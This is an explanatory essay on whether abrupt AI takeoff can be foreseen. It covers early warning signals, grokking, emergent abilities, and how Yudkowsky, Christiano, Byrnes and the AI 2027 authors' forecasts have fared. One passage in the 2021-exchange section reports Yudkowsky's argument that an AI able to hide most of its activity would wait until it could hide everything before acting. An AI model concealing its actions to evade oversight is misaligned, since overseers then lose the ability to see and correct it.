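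Testing a warning signal only on famous collapses can also make it seem more reliable than it is. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated 1,000 populations under constant conditions, so none was approaching a tipping point. Chance alone caused 266 of them to die out. Many of these had shown rising variance and correlation beforehand, because a healthy population collapses only after a run of bad luck, which looks like slow recovery. A researcher who studied only the 266 would conclude that the signals worked. Testing the signals only on past technological jumps would risk the same mistake.

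Chance can also cause real shifts that give no warning. Greenland warmed abruptly many times during the last ice age, and Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, examined a detailed ice core and found no significant rise in variance or correlation before these events. They concluded that random fluctuations had pushed the climate from one stable state to another, and that such shifts are unpredictable until they are about to happen. But *Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, a paper on the same warmings, reports weak signals when all the events are considered together.

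Ditlevsen and Johnsen also argue that variance and correlation must rise together, because a fall in κ raises both. Scheffer and colleagues had cited eight ancient climate shifts that followed a rise in correlation. Ditlevsen and Johnsen reject such evidence unless variance rose too.

### Dating an Atlantic collapse

The best-known recent use of these methods concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm water north. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used sea temperatures from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in for its strength. They estimated that the AMOC would collapse around 2057, with a 95 per cent interval of 2034 to 2128 in their preprint. The published interval was 2025 to 2095, which they later corrected to 2037 to 2109.

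Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026), in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse*, object that the equation behind these dates always contains a tipping point. They replaced it with a slightly more general equation that allows a collapse but doesn't require one. The new equation fitted the temperatures at least as well and predicted that the circulation would keep weakening smoothly. They used it to generate artificial records in which no collapse happens. When they applied the original method to those records, it still gave collapse dates around the middle of this century.

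The interval is also too narrow, even if the original equation is right. It depends heavily on a penalty that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen added to rule out some values of one parameter. Without the penalty, Morr and colleagues get an interval of 2042 to 2834 with the original code and 2042 to 5108 with their own. They don't deny that the circulation could collapse or that it may already be less stable.

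Researchers still disagree about what the AMOC record shows. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) and *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) state nearly opposite conclusions in their titles. Even perfect data might not settle the question early enough. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) compares 50,000 simulated records that end in collapse with 50,000 that don't, and finds that the standard indicators have no predictive skill 200 years ahead.

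Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, adds two difficulties that matter for AI. If conditions change quickly enough, a system can fall behind its shifting equilibrium and tip before conditions reach the critical value. And a one-off event has no earlier cases on which to test a prediction method.

### Would the signals work on AI progress?

In theory, the feedback threshold should produce critical slowing down. In Burtsev's model, a laboratory's lead from a lucky improvement fades more slowly as the reproduction number R rises towards 1, just as the fish population recovers more slowly from a loss as it nears its threshold. With the half-year delay and the research difficulty used earlier, the lead shrinks at a rate of about 0.40 a year when R is 0.5 and 0.07 a year when R is 0.9.

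Because a laboratory recovers slowly even far from the threshold, detecting the change from 0.40 to 0.07 would take about 60 years of data using correlation, or about 190 years using variance, according to Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's formulas. Large language models have existed for less than a decade, and conditions would have to stay nearly constant the whole time the data were collected.

The record of AI progress is also uneven. Companies release models at irregular intervals, and researchers replace benchmarks once models have mastered them. Boettiger and Hastings warn against filling gaps in a record by interpolation, because the interpolated points resemble their neighbours and so create correlation that wasn't there. Joining many benchmarks into one scale, as Ho and colleagues did, solves the problem of replaced benchmarks but not of irregular releases.

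AI ability has no resting level either. We could subtract the trend and study how far each model lies above or below it, but the result would depend on which trend we chose. If we fitted one straight line to a period in which progress sped up, the models would lie above the line for a while, then below it, then above it again, and these long runs would look like high correlation. The faster progress after April 2024, which Ho and colleagues link to reasoning models, could cause a false alarm in this way.

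Changes in staff and computing power could also hide a real signal. Ignoring the delay, a lead in Burtsev's model shrinks at a rate of vσ(1 − R), where v is the speed of progress and σ is how quickly research gets harder. If R rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while added staff and computing power double v, the rate stays the same. The laboratory would have moved halfway from its starting point to the threshold at R = 1, but its recovery from shocks would look the same as before.

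AI progress also fails the requirement that conditions drift slowly. When R is 0.5, the recovery time in the example is about two and a half years. The share of Anthropic's research that AI did with little supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent in five months. That share isn't R, but if R changes at a similar speed, conditions will change again before the system can settle.

The feedback threshold isn't a fold, because there is no second stable state beyond it. When R passes 1, small leads just begin to grow, very slowly at first. So even with a perfect measurement of critical slowing down, we couldn't tell whether R was about to stop at 1.05 or rise to 3.

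The method is even less suited to the generality threshold. If usefulness jumps because someone discovers a missing ability, there is no reason to expect recovery to slow beforehand. The same is true of the abrupt warmings in Greenland if chance caused them.

No known work applies these statistics to AI progress as a whole. Burtsev's model would be a natural starting point, but he doesn't estimate a recovery rate, variance or correlation from data. Given the problems above, a rise in variance or correlation in today's benchmark data would be very weak evidence that a threshold is approaching, and no rise would be equally weak evidence against it.

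### How Fermi's team saw the threshold coming

Fermi's team had a better method in 1942 because they knew the mechanism. With a steady neutron source, the count below the critical point is proportional to 1/(1 − k), so its inverse falls to zero as k approaches 1. In a simplified pile, the source alone might give a count of 100, and each new layer of graphite and uranium might raise k by 0.01.

| Layers | k | Neutron count | 1,000 divided by the count |
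|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.95 | 2,000 | 0.5 |
| 52 | 0.96 | 2,500 | 0.4 |
| 53 | 0.97 | 3,333 | 0.3 |
| 54 | 0.98 | 5,000 | 0.2 |

The counts rise faster and faster, but it is hard to tell from them alone where they would become infinite. The last column falls by 0.1 with each layer, so it will reach zero at layer 56. The real calculation was slightly more complicated because the pile's size and shape changed as it grew. Fermi's team corrected for this and plotted the result as they built, so they knew in advance roughly which layer would make the pile critical.

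The pile's power output would have given no such warning, since it was negligible until the last rod came out. Power is proportional to the neutron count, so the count gave the team no extra data. They could anticipate the threshold because they had a formula that converted the count into a distance from it, and they knew that each layer would bring the pile closer by a similar amount.

They could also pause for as long as they liked between steps. The neutron level takes about twice as long to settle each time 1 − k halves, so the pile showed critical slowing down. It was a nearly ideal case, with a steady source, a control variable that stayed where it was set, and a tipping point that physicists understood.

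Burtsev's model contains a similar formula. Suppose a laboratory gets a small, permanent boost from outside, such as a few extra researchers. If R is below 1 and nothing else changes, its lead eventually settles at 1/(1 − R) times what it would have been without feedback. The lead is twice as large when R is 0.5 and ten times as large when R is 0.9. If we could measure this multiplier at several levels of automation, we could plot its inverse and see whether it was approaching zero.

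But R may not rise in equal steps as laboratories automate more tasks, so extrapolating a straight line from the first few points could be badly wrong. We would also need to know how the laboratory would have done without the boost, and no company can wait years for the lead to settle. The reactor example is a good reason to measure the feedback itself, but it doesn't show that anyone can measure it as precisely in AI research.

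### Abrupt changes inside neural networks

Researchers can test more directly whether people can foresee abrupt changes in AI by studying neural networks during training. They can inspect a network at every stage and repeat the training as often as they like.

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, small circuits that continue a pattern from earlier in a text. If "Ada Lovelace" has already appeared and the model reads "Ada" again, an induction head makes it predict "Lovelace". In models with at least two layers, these circuits formed within a short period early in training, and the models' ability to use earlier text jumped at the same time. The overall error rate, which developers usually watch, showed only a small bump.

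Grokking is a more dramatic example. A network first memorises its training examples and does no better than chance on new ones, then, much later, suddenly gets the new ones right. Wang (2026) points out in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* that standard learning theory doesn't explain why a network that already fits its training data perfectly should later improve on new examples, or why it should do so abruptly.

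Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a small network's sudden improvement on new examples followed gradual changes inside it. They trained the network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. It had memorised its training examples after about 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes, it gradually built a circuit that turns each number into a rotation and combines the rotations, but its results on new examples stayed poor. Those results improved only afterwards, as the network got rid of what it had memorised.

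The team could track the hidden stage by removing the rotation frequencies from the network's output and measuring how much worse it did on the training examples. The more the network relied on the new circuit, the more its performance dropped. This kind of measurement, called a hidden progress measure, changes smoothly while the visible score stays flat. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes how researchers can track the parts of this circuit before the jump.

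Grokking is encouraging for threshold models because it clearly shows steady progress towards an abrupt change while results stayed flat. It is less useful as a source of warnings, because Nanda and colleagues learned what to measure by taking apart a network that had already grokked. They could then see the circuit forming in other networks trained on the same problem, but the measure does not apply to a network that learns to do something else.

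### Does the jump depend on the metric?

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues listed "emergent abilities" that larger language models had, smaller ones lacked, and nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these abilities seemed to appear suddenly because of how researchers scored the answers.

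Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number and gets no credit unless every digit is right. As with the twenty-step job, its score stays near zero and then climbs steeply, from 0.1 per cent when it gets half of the digits right to 60 per cent when it gets 95 per cent right. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 per cent of the supposed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two metrics, neither of which gave credit for near misses.

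They were right that such jumps needn't reflect a sudden change in the model. But if we need the whole number to be correct, the model's usefulness still jumps, whichever metric we use. Their argument is most helpful for forecasting, since accuracy per digit is a control variable that we can measure in small models. Someone who knew that the task had ten independent steps could have used it to predict the 60 per cent. But for most useful abilities, nobody knows in advance what the equivalent steps are.

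The choice of metric doesn't explain every abrupt shift. In grokking, the network's error on new examples falls abruptly even on a scale that gives credit for near misses. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) cites the dispute over metrics as a reason to define more carefully what is changing and what controls it.

### Predicting grokking in 2026

Recent work has moved from describing grokking to controlling its timing. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* identifies the overall size of a network's weights as a control variable and measures how changing it affects the delay before grokking. This is closer to Fermi's approach than to the ecologists' because it relies on a particular mechanism that researchers can adjust.

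*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a different mechanism. In its simplified networks, training gets stuck in a poor solution until random variation between updates knocks it out. The logarithm of the waiting time is proportional to the number of examples in each update divided by the size of the update. Doubling that ratio would therefore square the waiting time, for instance from 1,000 steps to a million.

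If this is right, researchers could predict the average delay well and still be unable to say when a particular network will grok. Critical slowing down wouldn't help them, for the same reason Ditlevsen and Johnsen gave for the ice-age warmings.

Other researchers look for a general sign of the transition. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) tracks patterns in the gradients, which are used to adjust a network's weights, and derives a measure that shows when the transition takes place in two kinds of network. This is useful for studying grokking, but marking a transition is easier than forecasting one. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) does aim to predict the transition, and it cites the review by Scheffer and colleagues, so ideas from ecology have at least reached research on individual networks.

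No single warning sign seems likely to work for every abrupt change in training. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* compares grokking with double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and falls again. In a simple linear model, double descent involves a fold, the kind of tipping point ecologists designed their signals to detect, but grokking appears to be a different kind of transition.

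Small networks are a much better place to develop warning signals than the history of AI, because AI progress as a whole happens only once. Boettiger and Hastings recommend repeated experiments to avoid being misled by selected cases, and a researcher can train a thousand small networks, including many that never grok, and count the false alarms. If a signal passed this test, a company might use it to predict that a large model was about to gain a particular ability during training, provided the company knew which circuit to look for. It would not show whether that ability would make AI research speed up by itself.

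## Which predictions have threshold theorists made that could fail before the threshold?

Even without a warning signal that works on AI as a whole, we can judge threshold models by what their supporters forecast. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory earns support only from predictions that could have gone wrong. One of his examples was Einstein's claim that the sun bends passing starlight by about 1.75 seconds of arc, twice as much as a Newtonian calculation gives. Astronomers measured the bending during the eclipse of 1919, and a much smaller value would have counted heavily against Einstein. Popper contrasted this with Alfred Adler's psychology. Adler could use feelings of inferiority to explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies saving one, so neither case tested his theory.

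A risky prediction is one that could turn out false and is likely under the theory but unlikely under its rivals. Suppose a theory gives an event a 90 per cent chance and its rival gives it 10 per cent. The odds on the theory against its rival rise ninefold if the event happens and fall to a ninth if it doesn't. If the chances are instead 16 and 8 per cent, the odds double if the event happens but fall by only about 9 per cent if it doesn't.

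Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who built on Popper's work, pointed out that one failed prediction rarely makes supporters abandon a theory, because they can change a side assumption and keep the core. He therefore judged research programmes by the results of such changes. In a progressive programme, they lead to new predictions, some of which come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return around 1758, and it did. In a degenerating programme, the changes only explain what has already happened. A threshold theorist who postpones the predicted shift every year it fails to occur has a degenerating programme, unless the revised theory also predicts something new.

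### What would count against a threshold claim?

Threshold theorists have made or implied several claims about the period before the threshold.

| Claim | What would count against it beforehand | Who else expects it |
|---|---|---|
| AI has little economic effect until late | Trillions of dollars of AI revenue a year | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Progress comes in large jumps | Steady gains in usefulness in most fields | Few gradualists |
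| One developer gets far ahead | Rivals stay within months of each other | Few gradualists |
| Research speeds up as AI does more of it | AI does most of the research at the old pace | Christiano |

While AI revenue is small, a small economic effect is a weak test of threshold models, because Narayanan and Kapoor also expect one, for other reasons. Faster research would be evidence for the feedback loop, but it wouldn't show that an abrupt shift lies ahead, because Christiano expects faster research too. Sudden jumps in capability or a large lead by one developer would better distinguish these views.

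Yudkowsky has suggested that one project is likely to gain a large lead, though he has not quite predicted it. In 2021 he thought a project might spend $1 billion on the right approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it, perhaps because most of the money was going to other approaches. The main developers have stayed close together. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models went from almost nothing to high scores on ARC-AGI-3 within the same nine months. This is evidence against one large company getting far ahead of the others, but it is little evidence about a small group working on something else.

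### The 2021 exchange

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) spent several hours looking for a forecast they disagreed on and failed to find one. Yudkowsky's examples of the Chicago pile and the Wright brothers' prototypes help explain why, because someone who measured only useful output would have recorded almost nothing before the threshold in either case. He thought an AI's own incentives could have the same effect. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can hide everything before acting, so a small gain in ability could completely change its behaviour.

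He also expected weaker AI to change society little until some system could bypass society's institutions. He said researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and trials and permissions cause the rest of the delay, so an AI that designs one in an hour helps very little. Christiano replied that AI could also improve factories, solar panels, robots and data centres, and that it was unlikely that every country would block all of these.

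Christiano and Yudkowsky each complained that the other wouldn't commit to specific predictions. Christiano said that Yudkowsky's model predicted extraordinary events at the end and nothing unusual before, so he couldn't tell what it ruled out. He said Yudkowsky had to name some events in advance if he wanted to claim later that they had proved him right. Yudkowsky found Christiano's milestones too vague. Christiano expected AI to make AI research twice as fast at some point, and Yudkowsky asked whether a tool that let people write a paper in one month instead of two would count. Christiano said it would if the whole field then moved twice as fast, after allowing for every bottleneck. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the field's speed.

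Christiano expected AI revenue to reach trillions of dollars before the end, and Yudkowsky called that picture "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. His prediction is risky because Christiano thinks the event likely and it could happen before any threshold. Yudkowsky was less definite about world growth of 10 per cent in a year. He said his model didn't rule it out, but that if AI were clearly the cause, it would sound much more like Christiano's view coming true. Neither has happened so far.

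Yudkowsky and Christiano had more trouble finding a bet that Yudkowsky could win early enough to collect the money. Christiano later suggested paying him if world output grew by 50 per cent in one year after growing by less than 10 per cent the year before. He admitted that this bet was unsatisfying because such growth might happen only just before the end.

The two also nearly bet on romantic chatbots but never settled the terms. Christiano said he would be pretty surprised if these earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky's impression was that the chatbots would reach $1 billion a year before cars could drive themselves freely on ordinary roads.

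### A gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky made specific forecasts about only one of their disagreements, which concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the forecasts.

| Event, in any contest from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Outcome |
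|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins a gold medal | 8% | 16% | Happened in July 2025 |
| AI solves the hardest problem | 4% | No forecast | Did not happen |

Yudkowsky said "at least 16%", which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano's own estimate for gold started at 4%. He raised it after looking through old contests and noticing how often four correct answers out of six would have been enough.

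Christiano set out detailed terms on the prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Developers had to finish the AI before the contest and could not adjust it after seeing the problems. It had to keep to the time limit and got no credit for partial solutions. It could produce many candidate proofs but had to choose one to submit. A company couldn't make a hundred separate attempts and report the best. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano had spoken of an AI built before the contest. Christiano said he would have raised his probability to 10 per cent if companies could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year.

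In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved four IMO problems, enough for a silver medal, but needed two to three days of computing. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that an experimental version of Gemini solved five a year later, within the time limit. IMO coordinators gave it 35 points out of 42. OpenAI announced the same score for one of its models, which three former medallists had graded. A prediction market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and Christiano confirmed the result.

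Christiano's other forecast held up, since neither system solved problem 6, the hardest of 2025. Google had solved problem 6 in 2024, but under Christiano's rule the hardest problem that year was problem 3, because it was in combinatorics and problem 6 was in algebra. Google's systems did not solve problem 3 or the other combinatorics problem.

### How much the medal should change anyone's mind

Christiano had written down in advance how he would react. He would give Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, a doubling of the odds, because 16 is twice 8. He would also raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50 per cent, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 per cent. But he thought the test had little to do with whether progress is continuous. AI theorem-proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate, and companies had invested little in it, so even he would not have expected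 smooth progress there.

Doubling the odds is right for comparing the two forecasts but too much for comparing the two theories, because neither man derived his number from a model of takeoff. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the numbers reflected their theories, and that otherwise both theories imply the same 12 per cent. Yudkowsky's theory then gives gold a 12.8 per cent chance and the other theory gives it 11.2 per cent, so the medal would raise someone's confidence in Yudkowsky's theory from 50 per cent to about 53. Astral Codex Ten reached a similar conclusion in 2022 without the arithmetic, recommending a small update towards Yudkowsky if AI won.

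Yudkowsky's forecast wasn't very distinctive either, since he thought, like Christiano, that AI would probably fail. One commenter on Christiano's post guessed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16 per cent, and another gave 30 per cent. The person who said 30 deserves more credit than Yudkowsky, whatever they believed about takeoff.

The way AI won also fits a gradual account fairly well. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than some that AI could already solve. On a difficulty scale devised by the coach of the American team, those five rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth rated 50. Two months earlier, Google's model had solved a problem rated 30. Epoch AI saw the medal mainly as a gain in reliability, since the models got one submission per problem and made no logical errors in the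 five. The gold medal was quick progress, but AI had won silver the year before.

People who had no stake in the takeoff debate also underestimated the speed of progress. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who forecast in 2021 that AI would score 30 per cent on MATH, a much easier test, by July 2025. He thought everyone else was too optimistic. Christiano said before the 2025 contest that progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. The Olympiad result is therefore good evidence that he and many others expected AI to improve too slowly, but weak evidence about whether it will improve abruptly.

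### The revenue test

In 2023 Christiano proposed a test that doesn't need fast-takeoff theorists to cooperate. He expected AI revenue to reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On a fast-takeoff view, this happens at a lower revenue, but nobody says how much lower, so he gave equal probability to each order of magnitude from $10 million to $10 trillion a year.

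That range covers six tenfold steps. If revenue reaches $1 billion without a takeoff, two steps have passed and two-thirds of the fast view's probability remains. Under the gradual view, revenue would be expected to get that far anyway, so the odds shift by 3 to 2 in that view's favour. At $100 billion, four steps have passed and a third of the fast view's probability remains, so the total shift is 3 to 1. Someone who began with even odds would then give the fast view a 25 per cent chance, and someone who began at one in three, as Christiano did, would give it about 14 per cent.

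Christiano estimated revenue from large, general AI systems at about $1 billion for 2023. Fortune, citing a securities filing, reported that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $68 billion a year. That by itself would cover 64 per cent of the range and shift the odds by 2.8 to 1. With OpenAI, Google and other AI companies included, the total is very probably above $100 billion, so the shift is at least 3 to 1. Even a total of $200 billion would raise the shift only to 3.5 to 1.

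The weak point is that Christiano chose the even spread on his opponents' behalf. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects a fast takeoff from a new kind of AI, objected that his own view makes no prediction about revenue from today's kind. He argued that conservation of energy doesn't determine how quickly tritium decays either, yet nobody concludes that it assigns equal probability to every half-life. He added that AI revenue of $1 billion was never in doubt, since the translation industry alone is worth about $60 billion a year.

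Christiano answered that anyone who predicts a fast takeoff also predicts that weaker AI won't transform the world first. If so, some level of AI revenue must count as evidence against their prediction, and they should specify that level. The table shows how much depends on the level they choose.

| Range over which the fast view spreads its expectations | Shift at $100 billion a year | Shift at $1 trillion a year |
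|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 3 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| $100 billion to $10 trillion | None | 2 to 1 |

The last row is probably closest to what Yudkowsky said in 2021. He wouldn't have been very surprised by ten more years without general AI, and he imagined that AI companies might be a hundred-billion-dollar industry by then. Shifting the odds 3 to 1 against him would be unfair, but if revenue passes $1 trillion without a takeoff, that will be much harder to reconcile with his view. Revenue would grow from $100 billion to $1 trillion in about three and a half years if it doubled annually, and in one year if it grew tenfold.

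Other threshold theorists say they never predicted bumpy progress at this stage. One wrote in reply to Christiano's supporters that people expected fast, discontinuous progress only once AI could do AI research and improve itself. He admitted that the smoothness so far had mildly surprised him. He also offered to bet at 2 to 1 that Christiano's output-doubling test would fail, because AI was getting more capable much faster than it was producing economic value. Astral Codex Ten reported that forecasters on Metaculus gave the test a 69 per cent chance of being met, about four points lower than before the debate. Such a bet could not be settled until output doubles at one speed or the other.

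### Gradual forecasts by the same standard

Christiano made more forecasts in 2021 than Yudkowsky did, so he had more chances to be wrong. He expected AI coding assistants to start out poor, improve steadily and greatly speed up programming well before any takeoff, and he was right about the direction. He also guessed that Codex, OpenAI's coding model, would quickly reach less than $10 million a year in revenue and then double annually, which comes to at most about $160 million a year by 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic said that its coding tool, Claude Code, had reached a revenue rate of $1 billion a year within six months of its public release.

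Yudkowsky half offered to bet on "literally anything else" happening to Codex than what Christiano had forecast. He would have won, but winning would have shown only that Christiano's forecast was too narrow. Yudkowsky said he would not be entitled to feel very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a huge leap within two years.

Christiano also predicted that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would lose its high profit margins as competitors caught up. Instead, its prices rose from about 2.9 times its production costs in the financial year that ended in January 2022 to four times in the year that ended in January 2025. He had proposed comparing its shares with those of TSMC, which manufactures its chips. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's shares had risen about eightfold since the conversation, and TSMC's less than threefold. This failure matters for takeoff because Christiano relies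 on competition to prevent large leads, and Nvidia kept one for years even though everyone could see how profitable its market was.

Christiano's central claim, that usefulness rises steadily when many people are working on it, has done better than these numbers. He says he would be surprised if a company spent $1 billion on a technology and then earned $100 billion a year from it. No AI company has come near that, and Claude Code followed several years of weaker assistants. But if any rise in revenue counts as steady as long as something worse came before it, the claim is no easier to refute than Yudkowsky's. Christiano avoided this problem by giving rates. For machine translation, he expected most growth to come in years when the market less than tripled.

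Narayanan and Kapoor's view has hardly been tested yet, because $100 billion in AI revenue is only about a thousandth of world output. If AI revenue kept growing at recent rates, that would be evidence against their view within a few years, well before revenue reached the tens of trillions of dollars that Christiano expects.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the lack of early predictions in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an outcome can be easy to predict even when the path to it is not. For instance, anyone can predict that a beginner will lose to the best chess program without being able to predict a single move. Yudkowsky had argued earlier that a good forecaster sticks to the few aspects of the future that are predictable. One of his examples was that someone will eventually build general AI, since people keep working on the problem and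 human brains show that it can be solved.

The distinction is sound, so vagueness about the path doesn't refute a claim about the endpoint. But we are sure who will win the chess game because the program has beaten thousands of people, and we have no such record for superintelligent AI. Physicists in the 1950s thought practical fusion power was an easy call, and a prediction without a date can't fail in the meantime.

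It also offers little help to threshold models, because a threshold is part of the path. An abrupt shift is a hard call by Yudkowsky and Soares's own standard. Christiano would accept the easy call about general AI, so the progress of the past few years supports both sides on that point.

### Byrnes's new paradigm

Byrnes gives a more definite account in *Foom & Doom*, a pair of 2025 essays. He thinks that a more brain-like design is on the path to superintelligence and that large language models are not. Once that design does anything impressive that existing AI can't, he expects it to need between zero and 30 more person-years of research to surpass people at nearly everything. Thirty person-years is less than four months' work for a hundred people. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, which puts a similar gap at millions of person-years.

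This prediction gives a number for a generality threshold, but outsiders could hardly test it in time, because the remaining work might take only weeks once they saw the first impressive result. One critic replied that researchers would first have a weaker, less efficient version that they could combine with language models, so its effects would become part of the existing trend. The critic used Go as a guide. DeepMind's self-taught program seems to have gained two to four standard deviations, measured against human players, for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, going from a good player to far beyond the best would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power.

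Another commenter argued that evolution found the human brain through small steps that must each have been useful, so engineers should find useful partial versions too. A third disagreed, arguing that evolution built the brain in working stages but engineers would be copying a finished one. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

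Byrnes's claim about language models is much easier to test. In 2023 he expected them to level off as tools that mainly assist skilled people rather than replace them. He thought they could recombine ideas from their training data very well, but could not keep inventing new concepts, correcting them and building on them for long without going astray. Many people in AI companies expected the opposite, so this was a risky prediction.

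Byrnes's prediction about language models has fared badly in mathematics. OpenAI's results of October 2026 mostly came from one agent and one prompt, which is hard to describe as assistance. The part about building on new concepts indefinitely is still open, because a proof that takes three hours of computing doesn't show that a model could run a research programme for years. In 2023 Byrnes also allowed that future systems might combine language models with other components and be much more capable. A defender could say that the models of 2026 are already such systems. Byrnes made this allowance in advance, so it isn't merely an excuse, but he didn't say how different a system would have to be. Any new model's success can therefore count as support for the new paradigm, which makes the prediction about language models hard to prove wrong.

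### The dates in *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and three others. The scenario follows a fictional company almost month by month. In early 2026, AI makes the company's algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster. In March 2027 the company has an AI that programs better than any person, and superintelligence follows around the end of the year. Because the scenario describes a feedback loop that strengthens by stages, it predicts visible changes before superintelligence arrives.

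Some of AI 2027's early figures were too high. It predicted that AI agents would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, by mid-2025, but the best models then scored about 75. When the AI Futures Project graded its forecasts for 2025, it found that measurable progress had been roughly 65 per cent as fast as predicted, though most of its descriptions of what AI would be like were about right. At that pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive 35 months after publication instead of 23, in about March 2028.

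The group has revised its dates more than once. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario appeared, because the scenario followed one of the likelier paths rather than his median. In December 2025, the group's new model put full automation of programming about three years later than its previous model had. In the spring of 2026, the group moved its estimates part of the way back toward the earlier dates.

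Lakatos would not object to revisions that make new predictions, as those by Kokotajlo and his colleagues do. They also publish their models and grade their own forecasts. A slower 2025 is evidence against their dates, but it is little evidence against the feedback loop, which could start later and still be as strong. The superhuman programmer is due in March 2027, and its arrival on time would mostly confirm their view of how fast AI's abilities grow. The 50 per cent speed-up, which was due in early 2026, is a better test of the loop itself.

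## What do measurements of AI research say about the distance to a threshold?

A 50 per cent speed-up like the one in *AI 2027* would show that AI helps with AI research, but not that the help builds on itself. Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct estimate of whether it does. They calculate that acceleration would become self-sustaining if each one-point gain on an index of AI capability raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Their rough estimate for the period since early 2025 is 9 per cent, and they think it is rising.

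The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on the common scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on it than Claude Opus 4.7, and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025.

### Where the 15 and the 9 come from

Among past models, a tenfold increase in training compute goes with a gain of about 15 points, so one point takes roughly 15 per cent more compute. (The slope is 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, and 1/6.5 is 0.15.) Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so one point also takes algorithms that are about 15 per cent more efficient. They also assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so 15 per cent more efficiency takes about 15 per cent more effort. The loop sustains itself if a model that is one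 point better increases research effort by at least about 15 per cent.

They base the 9 per cent on a poll in which Anthropic staff estimated that a model called Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, and on the assumption that AI gave no clear benefit in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out at 9 per cent a point. At 15 per cent a point, productivity would have risen a little over ninefold.

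Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only people's work, and research needs chips too. If people's work makes up a third of research effort and the rest stays fixed, a fourfold uplift multiplies total effort by only about 1.6, or 3 per cent per point.

But an average over 16 points can obscure a recent increase in the gain per point. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average is still 9 per cent a point, while the figure for the last four is 19 per cent. Also, the poll was about Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points separate two other models.

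The points on the index may not all represent the same amount of improvement. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has units like degrees Celsius, where each extra degree is the same increase in temperature. If a point near the top of the index represents more improvement than a point lower down, comparing the 15 with the 9 is misleading. Rescaling every point equally would not affect the comparison, because both numbers would change in the same proportion.

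In a METR note, two of the paper's economists call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They say the most uncertain part is the link from better models to faster algorithmic progress.

### Estimates of r

The 15 per cent also depends on r, the returns to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 by assuming that efficiency and effort grow equally fast. A higher r lowers the requirement, because the same effort then produces more efficiency.

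Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares two of these estimates with three others: its own, one for computer vision by Davidson and Houlden (2025), and one for computer chess by Erdil and colleagues (2024). The last column of the table shows the 15 per cent requirement divided by each central value.

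| Source | Area | Central r | Range | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 8% |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 12% |
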